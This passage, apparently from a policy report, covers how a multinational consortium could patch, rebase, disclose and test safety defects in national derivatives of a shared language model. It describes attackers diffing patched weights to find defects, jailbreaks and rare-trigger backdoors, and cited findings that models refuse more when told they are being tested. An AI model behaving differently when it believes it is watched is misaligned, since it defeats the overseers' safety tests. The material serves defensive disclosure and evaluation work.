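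Automated tools backport patches less reliably when the patch has to be adapted to the old version. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five tools under common rules. The best was PortGPT, an agent that took about two minutes and cost $0.38 per patch. It succeeded on 85.2% of patches that needed no adaptation, 49.4% of those that needed changes such as new names, and 24.0% of those that needed a different structure. PortGPT ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models could probably achieve much higher rates.

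In *Keeping Up with the Kernel*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to rebasing. They asked DeepSeek Flash, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to adapt old Linux drivers, the programs that control hardware, to a changed kernel. In 134 tasks, the old driver no longer compiled. The models' drivers compiled in 78% to 82% of these tasks and strictly matched the human developers' versions in 33% to 41%. In another 182 tasks, the old driver still compiled but needed updating, and the models matched the developers in about 3%.

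Strict matching can reject correct drivers, since two different programs can both be correct. The researchers also reviewed 50 of DeepSeek's drivers from the harder group that compiled but differed from the developers' versions. They accepted ten. Another 23 missed the required update altogether, and 16 contained new defects. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode off and GPT at low effort, so more reasoning might improve the results.

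Every rebase of a model resembles the harder group. If the arrays of weights have the same shapes, adding them always produces a model that runs, and there is no equivalent of a compiler error to warn the holder if the result is wrong. The paper also describes a 2016 incident in which a developer used one automatic rule to update seven drivers for LED lights. Four of them handled memory differently, and the rule introduced a bug in those four that lasted more than four years. A weight patch that suits most derivatives could similarly damage the others.

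Companies are nevertheless using such tools. In July 2026 Red Hat and IBM began selling AI-assisted backports for software that customers already run, with an initial catalogue of more than 6,500 packages. Their announcement includes no accuracy figures. These tools rewrite code and can't patch weights, but a holder could use them on the software around its model.

### Rerunning the national training

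The most thorough of the three ways to rebase a derivative is to repeat the national training on the new base. This works even if the new base has a different structure or tokenizer, and the training can adapt to whatever has changed. The holder needs the original data, the recipe (the order of the training stages and their settings) and enough computing power.

Retraining doesn't guarantee a safe result. Training on harmless national text could weaken a corrected base's refusals too, as it weakened Qwen3-4B's in the Arabic experiment. If the defect came from the holder's own tuning, repeating that tuning unchanged would probably bring it back.

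### Adding the old difference to the new base

A holder who can't afford to retrain can subtract the old base's weights from its derivative's and add the difference, Δ, to the new base. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They tuned the 8-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3.0 on about 15,000 examples each in Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each Δ to Llama 3.1 without further training. The scores are percentages on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would give about 25%.

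| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.0, tuned | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 plus old Δ | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

The Turkish tuning carried over fully, which mattered because the newer Llama was worse at Turkish than the older one. But in Sinhala, the new model already beat the tuned old one, and adding Δ made it slightly worse. A holder should therefore first test the new base on its own, which may no longer need all of the national tuning.

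Even the identical Turkish scores of 43.2 don't prove that the model behaved the same after the move. Researchers use the term "negative flip" for an answer that changes from right to wrong after an update. If negative flips lowered the score by ten points and newly correct answers raised it by ten, it would stay at 43.2, but users would lose nearly a quarter of the answers that had been correct. To detect this, a holder has to compare the two models question by question.

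Whether Δ carries over also depends on how far apart the two bases are. Lin and colleagues took five saved copies of OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining, and tuned each on the same mathematics problems. The last copy scored 65.5% on a school mathematics test before tuning and 75.5% after. Adding Δ from the copy just before it instead gave 77.1%. Adding Δ from the earliest copy, taken about a third of the way through the first stage of pretraining, cut the score to 19.6%.

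After further tuning, even that damaged model recovered and scored 78.6%, better than a model tuned without first adding Δ. Adding Δ also made the later training converge faster. A holder with a modest amount of computing power could therefore add Δ and then tune the model further. All of these experiments used fairly light tuning and tested knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and following instructions, so they are weak evidence about refusals or about a derivative with billions of words of extra pretraining.

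Transferring Δ is harder when the two bases come from separate pretraining runs, because they may represent similar information in different coordinates. The part of Δ that adjusts one feature in the old base may then alter something unrelated in the new one. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy that uses a few labelled examples to work out which way each weight in the new base should move, then drops the parts of Δ that point the other way.

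Other methods translate Δ, and these also work when the bases have layers of different widths. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, match the two models' internal activity on the same inputs. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, also match the gradients, which show how a change in each layer's output would affect the error. From a small set of examples they calculate one rotation for each layer's inputs, R_in, and one for its outputs, R_out. In outline, the translated difference is

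Δ_new = R_outᵀ Δ R_in

Son and colleagues report better results than earlier methods and a much smaller gap to direct fine-tuning, though they don't claim to have closed it. For a national model, this is a promising shortcut, but it can't yet replace retraining.

### Reattaching an adapter

A holder that trained an adapter and kept it separate can attach that adapter to the new base. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested this by moving adapters from Llama 3.1 to several updated versions. The results depended on the kind of update, because some updates change the internal activity that an adapter relies on.

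Sometimes the adapter doesn't fit the new base at all. *Heirloom* (2026) deals with small personal adapters on phones, where the new base has fewer layers, a larger vocabulary and a different attention mechanism in most layers. It proposes letting the new model learn from the old personal model, so the phone doesn't have to keep the user's labelled data. A country that had lost its training data could try something similar, with its old derivative as the teacher. But the old derivative's answers could pass on its defect, so the country would have to screen them.

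### When patching and rebasing are the same

Suppose the core team changes nothing in the base except to add the safety patch p. A holder can add p to its derivative or add Δ to the corrected base, and gets the same weights either way:

(base + Δ) + p = (base + p) + Δ

Reattaching an adapter usually gives the same result. The common type, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to the frozen weights, and that product is another Δ.

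In this situation, a holder can't fix a failed patch by adding Δ to the corrected base instead. In the toy case with two weights, derivative B's Δ was exactly −p, so adding it to the corrected base restores the defective base. Retraining could give a different result because it doesn't reuse Δ. The holder could also change the strength of p or Δ, so that the two methods no longer produce the same weights.

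A new base version will usually contain more than the patch. Call everything else c, so that the new base is base + p + c. Then

patched derivative = base + Δ + p

rebased derivative = base + Δ + p + c

A holder choosing between patching and rebasing is therefore deciding whether to take c. It may contain new capabilities and fixes for defects that nobody has labelled. It will also contain the contributions from other members that the core team has merged since the last version, and these may have new defects. A holder that rebases takes all of this at once, as Arch and Fedora do. A government might reasonably want several months to examine other countries' contributions before putting them into a public service, but a dangerous defect has to be fixed sooner than that.

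The sums also assume that the old and new bases have the same structure. If the consortium changes the architecture, the holder has to retrain, translate Δ or use its old derivative as a teacher. Tapestry may face this problem when it moves, as planned, from an adopted base to one of its own. Partners who made derivatives in the first phase can't expect simply adding Δ to work unless the consortium starts the new base from the adopted model's weights.

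### Maintenance branches and support periods

A consortium that merges contributions every few weeks can't expect 20 countries to rebase every time. If it publishes safety fixes only as part of the newest base, holders who don't accept the latest merges won't get the fixes. So it needs to keep patching some older versions separately, as the Linux developers do.

Suppose the core team releases base 1.0 and keeps a frozen copy. New contributions go only into the main line, which becomes 1.1 and later 2.0. When somebody finds a defect, the team fixes the main line and checks which supported versions also have it. For each of those, the team trains a fix from the frozen copy, without any new contributions, and publishes the result as, say, 1.0.1. The difference between 1.0.1 and 1.0 is then a clean p. The next fix starts from 1.0.1, and the team tests it together with the first, since patches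 can interfere with each other.

A core team could automate the checking and the first attempts at a fix for every supported base. SeaGL's *Kernel backport automation and validation in CentOS/RHEL* (2025) describes a system for Red Hat's kernels that automatically attempts a backport when a new CVE is announced and submits successful attempts as proposed changes.

Each branch takes work to maintain, so the team can't support every version for long. Linux developers maintain most kernel branches for two or three months and only selected ones for years, in some cases six. Debian's security team supports a release for three years and says that supporting even two at once is "already difficult enough". A new consortium probably couldn't provide ten-year support like Red Hat's, and few holders would want a ten-year-old language model.

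If a new long-term base appears every I months and a holder needs R months to rebase and test its derivative, each base needs at least I + R months of support. With yearly releases and six months of work, that is 18 months. A holder that wants to skip every second release needs 2I + R, or 30 months. The core team would then support two or three versions at a time. If it released a base every three months and supported each for 30 months, it would support ten versions at a time.

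The consortium should publish these dates before a holder chooses a base. It should also announce promptly when it can't fix a supported version, for instance because the only remedy is to repeat the pretraining without some of the data. Red Hat has a "will not fix" status for such cases. After support ends, a holder or a company could keep patching the old base, as Red Hat did with PHP 5.3, but somebody would have to pay for it. The AI Alliance's overview of Tapestry's work groups includes neither a support period nor a group responsible for old base versions.

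### Choosing for a particular derivative

A holder can patch now and rebase later, which will often be best for a serious defect. If no patch works, the holder can put a filter in front of the model or suspend the affected service while it retrains. The considerations below can conflict. For example, a derivative with heavy national pretraining is a poor candidate for a patch, but a patch may still be the holder's best option if the training data is gone.

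| Consideration | Patch the old version when | Rebase when |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The defect is dangerous and the holder needs a fix within days | The defect can wait for the next planned move, or only a new base removes it |
| Distance from the base | Tuning was light and the tokenizer is unchanged | Heavy tuning makes the patch fail; retrain, since adding Δ would probably fail too |
| Data and recipe | They are lost or incomplete | The holder has both and can repeat the training |
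| Computing power | The holder can afford tests but little training | The holder can afford retraining, or the bases are close enough to add Δ and tune briefly |
| Need for stable behaviour | Hospitals, courts or other users have checked the current model and rely on it | Users want the new abilities and the holder has time to compare answers one by one |
| Support for the old base | The core team still issues fixes for it | Support has ended or will end before the holder could finish a later move |

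## Warning holders before a fix is public

Holders need time to patch or rebase their derivatives. The core team can give them some of that time by telling them about a defect before it tells the public. Security teams call this period of agreed secrecy an embargo.

Without an embargo, holders and attackers learn of the defect on the same day, and the attackers may well be faster. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, now treats the time from a patch to an attack as roughly zero (Silvanovich, *Policy and Disclosure*, 2026). But an embargo also leaves the defect open while holders prepare, and their users are safe only if nobody else finds it.

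### From private report to public release

Somebody who finds a flaw in the Linux kernel reports it privately to the developers responsible for that code and, on a first report, copies the kernel's security team. The report must name the exact versions affected and include a way to reproduce the flaw, according to *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). The security team reserves its mailing list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and threaten many users.

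The flaw also needs a CVE number, so that everyone involved can refer to it by the same name. For most software, organisations authorised by the CVE Program can reserve a number during the embargo, "for a time (short or long)", according to the program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024). Kernel flaws normally get a number only after a fix is available. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), one number covers all products that are vulnerable because they share code.

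Once a fix exists, the reporter writes to linux-distros, a private mailing list for Linux distributions' security staff, and proposes a publication date. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allows members to use the information only to prepare a fix for their own users, and to share it only with colleagues who need it for that work. They can't ship the fix before the publication date, even without saying what it fixes. A member who leaks the information must tell the reporter and the list at once, then investigate how the leak happened.

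On the agreed date, the reporter posts the details to a public list, and the distributors can release their prepared updates. The public message must be detailed enough for outsiders to make their own fix, though the reporter can hold back attack code for up to about 30 days. Whoever issued the CVE number should publish its record within 24 hours of making the number public, and must do so within 72 hours.

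The CVE Program sets no limit on the embargo itself. Other bodies do, but they start counting at different points.

| Who sets the limit | When the count starts | Longest embargo |
|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | First message to the list | 14 days, preferably under seven |
| Linux kernel security team | When a fix is ready | Traditionally seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases; none for bugs found with AI |
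| Project Zero | Report to the supplier | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 |

Project Zero used to give users a further 30 days to install a fix. It dropped this because attackers can now work out a flaw from the patch almost immediately. The team is shortening the main deadline in stages because suppliers warned that a sudden cut could expose users, and that companies unable to meet the new deadline might stop trying. National holders with small security teams could also stop trying if they were given a deadline they could not meet.

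*Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, gives broader advice for flaws that affect many suppliers. It recommends setting up processes and relationships in advance, using a coordinator where appropriate and responding quickly if the news gets out early.

### Embargoes that held and embargoes that failed

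linux-distros handled 139 embargoes from January to October 2026, with a median length of 6.7 days, according to Openwall (2026). The longest lasted almost 58 days, but the public message that ended it dismissed the report as "AI slop".

The embargo held for Infinity Core, a set of kernel flaws with six CVE numbers. The reporter wrote to the list on 12 October, with publication planned for 16:00 UTC on 16 October. The public message appeared four minutes after the planned time. No leak brought the date forward, though some information may still have leaked.

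Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take over a Linux machine, became public about four hours into a planned five-day embargo. Hyunwoo Kim had reported it to the Linux maintainers on 30 April 2026, according to The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug*. On 7 May Kim sent the details to the linux-distros mailing list, with publication planned for 12 May. The embargo terms, quoted in *Dirty Frag Vulnerability Made Public Early*, provided for immediate publication if a third party released an attack, and someone released one that same day.

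A researcher who goes by SiCk built at least one of the attacks in circulation without a leak, by reading a fix in the kernel's public networking code and recognising what it was for. James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, quotes SiCk, who denies having had contact with people on the private list or knowing the planned date. Distributors on the list got four hours' warning, and those outside it got none. A core team that put a corrected base in a public repository before warning its holders would make the same mistake.

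Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let programs read data they should not have access to, were under embargo for much longer. Google's researchers told the chip makers in June 2017, and the companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and worked out some of the details, so the companies published on 3 January instead. Smaller cloud companies, the developers of the OpenBSD operating system and the US government's cybersecurity team had received no warning. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some Chinese companies before it told the US government. In a consortium of states, the core team could lose a member over a mistake of this kind.

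Short limits can also cause problems. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) concedes that 14 days might not be enough for many of the processor flaws handled since 2017, and says that almost none of them went through the list. He also quotes a former subscriber at SUSE who complained that people get around the limit by sharing the information beforehand and telling the list late. If a consortium set its limit too low, the core team's closest partners could likewise be the only ones to get a useful warning.

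The list's rules also deliberately exclude some distributions. A distribution needs a public record, at least a year long, of releasing fixes within ten days of publication. It must have users outside its own organisation, and it normally can't be just a rebuild of another distribution. The reasoning is that early notice does little for the users of a distributor that takes months to act. Applied to national models, these rules would exclude every new holder and any ministry that had built its own model from the national derivative. A consortium would do better to admit every registered holder at first and remove those that repeatedly leaked or ignored warnings.

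### What a patched model reveals

Anyone with both the old and the corrected base can get the patch by subtracting one from the other. The defect can't be read directly from the resulting list of numbers, but an attacker can run both models on the same prompts and look for answers that changed. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers the defect, 10,000 prompts should trigger it about ten times. The chance of missing it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

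Attackers can compare the model's answers before and after a patch to find what it fixed, and this is easiest when the patch changes nothing else. If the core team bundles the fix with six months of other improvements, thousands of answers will change and the important ones will be harder to pick out. But holders then can't take the fix without the rest, and a patch containing only the fix suits them best.

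A model's internal activity can also reveal what it was fine-tuned on. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues compared models' activity on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. When they added the difference back into the model, it wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. Mixing ordinary text into that data largely removed this signal. These experiments didn't involve safety patches, but a patch that teaches a model to refuse one kind of request is also narrow fine-tuning. Li and colleagues had to include harmless examples anyway to keep their patched models usable, so adding ordinary text might take little extra work.

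A backdoor would be harder to find by comparing answers, since ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. A jailbreak may need no comparison, because once someone posts the text, every reader has a working attack. Copying it takes seconds, whereas even software projects with automatic updates took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a fix. A jailbreak could therefore easily reach users of every national derivative before the patch does.

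How long an embargo should last depends on what the holders have to do. Li and colleagues computed their patch in about 21 minutes, and a thousand test queries are manageable for a national service, so two weeks could be enough for patching and testing. A holder that had to repeat its national training would need longer, and could use the embargo only to install a filter or prepare to suspend its service.

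It is also unclear which defects would get a CVE number. The CVE Program forbids refusing a number solely because the product is AI, but a vulnerability must have a security impact, so a model getting a country's National Day wrong wouldn't count. Under its rules, getting past "inherently imperfect detection" shouldn't normally count either, which could be read as excluding many jailbreaks. A backdoor planted by a malicious contributor fits the rules better, because they allow numbers for products that someone has modified to make them malicious. A consortium would need to number all other defects itself, using one number per defect for all the derivatives that inherited it.

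### The risk of telling twenty holders

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose the core team warns 20 holders, and each has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

If the 1% applies to each person, and five people at every holder know, the chance of a leak rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. This is a strong argument for the need-to-know rule on linux-distros.

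An 18% risk looks like a reason to warn fewer holders, but leaving a holder out also has a cost. Suppose every holder needs 14 days to prepare and the embargo lasts 14 days. If the secret holds, the derivatives of warned holders have no exposure after publication and each of the others has 14 days. If it leaks on the first day, all of them are exposed for 14 days. With N derivatives, k warned holders and a leak probability L, the expected exposure in derivative-days is

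14 × [N × L + (N − k) × (1 − L)]

With 20 derivatives, publishing a fix immediately without warning any holders gives 280 derivative-days of exposure. Warning ten holders first reduces that to about 153, and warning all 20 reduces it to about 51. In this case, the reduction is well worth the higher risk of a leak.

The same sum shows when to leave somebody out. A new recipient with leak risk r gains 14 days of protection with probability 1 − r, provided nobody else leaks. With probability r it costs each of the other k − 1 warned holders 14 days. Warning it therefore reduces total exposure only if

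1 − r > (k − 1) × r, or r < 1/k

For the twentieth holder, the threshold is a 5% chance of leaking the secret. A holder with a 10% chance of leaking it is therefore too risky to warn, at least if all derivatives matter equally.

This leaves out people who find the defect for themselves. If there is a 2% chance of that each day, and the leak risk stays at 18% whatever the length of the embargo, the chance that the secret lasts is 71% for a week, 62% for two weeks and 13% for 90 days. The 2% is invented, like the other figures, but AI tools have made searching for flaws much faster, which reduces the chance of keeping the secret most for long embargoes.

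### Holders that must tell their governments

A holder may have a legal duty that overrides its promise of secrecy. China's rules on flaws in network products, which took effect in September 2021, required a product's maker to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it. They also barred people from disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A holder bound by such rules would have to report within the first two days of a 14-day embargo. If it found a defect itself, it might be free to tell the core team but not the other holders. The rules cover hardware and software, but it is debatable whether they cover a file of weights.

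In December 2021 the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months as punishment for late reporting. The company had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source software library, and had told Log4j's developers without promptly telling the ministry.

There is less evidence that governments exploit the flaws they receive this way. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that China's rules had probably contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese state groups using previously unknown flaws. The timing is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that any particular report reached an attacker. Other governments face the same temptation. The United States, for example, has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw its agencies know about or keep it for their own use. Many intelligence agencies would be interested in a defect that let them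 extract private records from another country's health service.

If 19 holders each have a 1% leak risk and the twentieth has a 25% risk because it must report the defect to a government that might exploit it, warning all 20 gives an expected exposure of about 107 derivative-days. Leaving out the twentieth gives about 60, so by this measure the core team should leave it out. But users in that country would then go unprotected for two weeks, and their government would discover that it had joined on unequal terms, which a consortium might not survive if it happened twice.

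Shorter notice for everyone is less divisive. If all holders get the details two days before publication, a government that receives a report has at most two days to use it. But slower holders won't be ready. Whichever option the consortium prefers, it should ask members to declare their reporting duties before they join, so that nobody discovers a conflict during an embargo.

### Existing channels for AI flaws

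In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system for reporting AI flaws. It would include a standard report format, disclosure programmes in which developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to every developer whose system might have the flaw. Of these, a consortium most needs the shared infrastructure, because a jailbreak for its base model may also work on models from outside the consortium.

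CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, already does some of this work. In April 2025 it published a single note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. Coordinators can therefore treat a text-only attack much like a software flaw, though publishing a note does not fix the affected models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Its members are large developers of frontier models, so a national laboratory that tunes a shared base would probably hear of a flaw only through the core team. If Tapestry starts from another company's open model, the core team will need a contact at that company.

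### Choosing when to publish

Software developers have been moving towards immediate publication. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, proposed that any security bug found by AI should count as public. Tarreau (2026) answered his message in *Documentation*. Under the kernel's current rules, fixes for such bugs go straight into the public process. The security team had noticed that several researchers tend to find the same bug, often on the same day, so secrecy "would protect nobody". The details needed to reproduce the bug still go to the maintainers privately. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now takes reports of low- and medium-severity bugs in public, as Bressers (2026) describes in *Dear Open Source Developers*.

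Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, disagrees, arguing that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. The kernel's reasoning also depends on having many developers who can act on a public report within hours. Most national holders would have only a handful of people, with no practice at responding to such reports. For them, immediate publication makes sense when the defect is already circulating, because withholding the report would then keep only the holders uninformed.

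A short embargo suits a defect that outsiders are unlikely to find soon and that holders can patch within about two weeks, such as a backdoor with a rare trigger. The case for an embargo is weaker for a jailbreak that anybody could find by testing one of 20 public services.

The core team can also notify holders in stages. It would first send every holder an updated filter without describing the defect, then give the details to a few named people at each institution, and publish a week or so later. It could withhold the test prompts for longer, as linux-distros allows for attack code. Silvanovich urges suppliers to prepare measures other than patches, since defenders may not be the first to find a flaw.

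linux-distros forbids this kind of unexplained early fix because attackers can take a distributed program apart. A filter on a holder's own servers gives away less. Outsiders see only that some answers have changed, and they have to ask the right questions to notice. The method does nothing for weights that a holder has already published, and a filter that worked from a list of forbidden phrases would reveal the defect to everyone who received it.

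Staged notice also means asking governments to install a filter in their national services without knowing why, which is close to what Tapestry's members joined to avoid. Some would refuse. The core team could let them inspect the filter and test it for over-refusal first, though this would take a few days and might reveal the defect. For a dangerous defect that isn't yet public, staged notice still looks better than sending full details to 20 institutions on the first day. The holders should also agree in advance, as Kim and the distributors did, that the core team will publish immediately if an attack appears.

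## Testing a repaired derivative

A holder can add a weight patch correctly and still have the defect, so a model, unlike a software product, shouldn't be called fixed just because it contains the fix. A derivative should count as fixed only if the original failure no longer occurs and reworded versions of the same attack don't work either. The model must also have kept its national abilities, and its refusals of harmless requests must not have risen beyond a set limit. The holder should choose that limit before the repair, since anyone who has just spent two weeks on a patch will be tempted to accept whatever increase it causes.

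### The order of the test

The holder first freezes a copy of the derivative from before the repair and another from after it. Each copy should include the weights, the number format, the sampling settings and the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a service places before every conversation. Omitting even one of these can change the results. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that, without its system prompt, the largest Hindi model's safety score in Hindi fell from 94.8% to 93.0% and one of its translation scores fell by half.

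Both copies then go through the same tests. The limits in this table are only examples.

| Order | Prompts | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The core team's reproduction set | The old copy shows the defect and the new one doesn't |
| 2 | Hidden variants | No failures on 300 independent prompts |
| 3 | Both sets in the national language, and mixed with English | The same standard in each language |
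| 4 | Harmless look-alikes | Refusals rise by no more than two points |
| 5 | Local task benchmarks | No score falls by more than one point, and few right answers turn wrong |

The quickest test comes first, so a useless patch fails within an hour. The prompt variants used for testing have to stay hidden from whoever makes the patch, because training can fit a patch to the prompts used to make it. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of each prompt collection to compute their patches and reported scores only on the other 40%. Prompts from one collection tend to resemble each other, so a core team should go further. It could ask people who had no part in the repair to place the same dangerous request in a long conversation or a document, or to reword it in another profession's jargon.

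The prompts should also look like ordinary use. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, told four models, including Sarvam-M, an Indian derivative of a Mistral model, that a conversation was a formal safety test. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 14.4 percentage points on average in five Indian languages and by 10.6 in English. In the Indian languages, refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 6.9% to 11.3%. Prompts that reveal a test can therefore make a repaired model look both safer and more prone to over-refusal than it is.

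### How many prompts are enough

As in the search for affected derivatives, the chance that n independent prompts all miss a failure rate of p is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 prompts,

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit p on the failure rate is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly 3/n. The limit is therefore about 4% after 75 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

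This standard can fail a good repair, because a derivative that fails on only 0.2% of prompts has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 300. The holder could plan for 473 prompts and allow one failure, which supports the same claim. It has to choose before the test starts, because extending a failed test until it passes makes the stated confidence false. A 1% failure rate may also be too high for a dangerous defect. At that rate, a national service that receives 10,000 such requests a month would give about 100 dangerous answers.

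The calculation assumes independent trials, so 50 prompts in six languages don't count as 300 trials. For this reason, Garg and colleagues grouped all the versions of a prompt in their statistics. Repeating a prompt doesn't add an independent trial either, but it catches attacks that work only sometimes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, ran every prompt ten times after finding in simulations that single answers were too noisy. A sensible plan is to run 300 different prompts several times each and count a prompt as a failure if any of its answers is unsafe.

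Measuring over-refusal takes more prompts than people might expect. Suppose the holder tests a derivative on 500 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and after the repair it refuses 20 that it used to answer and answers 10 that it used to refuse. Refusals have risen by two points, with a standard error of about √(20 + 10)/500, or 1.1 points, so the true rise could be anywhere from about zero to four points. With 2,000 prompts and the same proportions, the range is about one to three. To show that the rise is below two points, the holder needs either a measured rise well under two or several thousand prompts.

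The result holds only for prompts like the ones in the test, including their language. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers in 375 attempts to the same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

### Safety in one language and not in another

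Tapestry's holders will mostly serve people in languages other than English, while the core team may well make its patches from English examples. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested this kind of correction on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, computing a safety direction from English prompts and adding it while the model ran. The share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

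Retraining a model to refuse can have the same weakness. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had deliberately removed. They retrained these models on examples in one or more of 12 European languages and tested them on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The model with 70 billion weights gave the following shares of unsafe answers.

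| Languages in the retraining | English | Slovak | Slovenian | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.05% | 13.5% | 19.8% | 5.1% |
| Six widely used languages | 0.4% | 5.8% | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

The 12-language version had 12 times as many training examples as the English one, which probably explains part of the gap. The 8-billion-weight model showed the opposite pattern, averaging 2.5% unsafe answers after English-only training and 3.5% after training on all 12 languages. So the holder can't infer from another model's results how well an English-only repair will work in other languages.

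Models that nobody has tampered with also show large gaps between languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten languages with plenty of text online, but 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Refusal rates in those six languages varied widely by model, from 28.8% for Qwen to 70.3% for Gemma. Results also depend on the test used. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports that a Qwen3 model with safety training only in widely used languages gave unsafe answers 5.9% of the time on one multilingual test and 23.4% on another.

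English isn't always the safest language, though. Of the 61 model configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 failed most often in English. Averaged over all its configurations, Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and few of the Bengali refusals came from the model misunderstanding the question. A holder that serves speakers of both English and its national language has to pass the test in both languages.

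People also mix languages within a sentence, and many Hindi speakers type Hindi in Latin letters. Most of the models tested in *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) scored below 50% at recognising harm in such text. Filters have a milder form of the problem. In *Going PLACES* (2026), 2.13% of mixed-language prompts got past a filter that had flagged the same prompts in English. That share is small, but an attacker can try many phrasings until one works.

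### The Hindi Nanda models

Singh and colleagues' Nanda-87B is a useful case because its developers wrote their own national safety tests. They made it from Llama 3.1 70B by adding layers, extending the tokenizer with Hindi word pieces and training on 65 billion tokens of Hindi. A patch made for Llama would probably not fit a derivative changed this much, so its holder would depend heavily on testing.

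The main safety set has 1,055 English questions, with Hindi translations that experts checked by hand. Native speakers wrote a smaller set directly in Hindi, with culturally sensitive requests that a translated test would miss. These are the shares of safe answers.

| Model | English | Translated Hindi | Written in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat version | 88.9% | 82.8% | 68.9% |
| Sarvam-M | 90.5% | 81.8% | 85.3% |
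| Nanda-87B | 95.8% | 94.8% | 93.4% |

The translated questions would have hidden most of Llama's weakness in Hindi. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) likewise recommends tests that go beyond translated benchmarks. But the drop from 82.8% to 68.9% is hard to interpret because the developers scored the native set by a different rule. They also report that the native set has 212 prompts, while the percentages in the table fit 122. The main test set and Nanda's safety training drew on the same English collection, which may inflate Nanda's score.

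Neither set measures over-refusal, but Nanda's developers addressed it in training. Their annotators wrote 50,000 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and 20,000 of these went into the training data. A holder could keep a few thousand such questions out of training and use them as the look-alikes in its acceptance test.

To test national abilities, it could use BhashaBench, a set of Hindi questions on farming, law, finance and traditional medicine. Nanda-87B scored 47.1% and Llama's chat version 42.6%. A repair that lowered Nanda's score by 4.5 points would erase that lead.

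Somebody also has to score the answers, and a language model used as the judge can miss failures. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which national AI safety institutes and other government bodies tested two open models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The language model that judged the answers disagreed with human annotators in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it. With error rates like these, "no failures in 300" could mean that the judge missed them. A speaker of the language should read every answer to the prompts that triggered the old defect, plus a random sample of the rest.

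### How a repair can fail later

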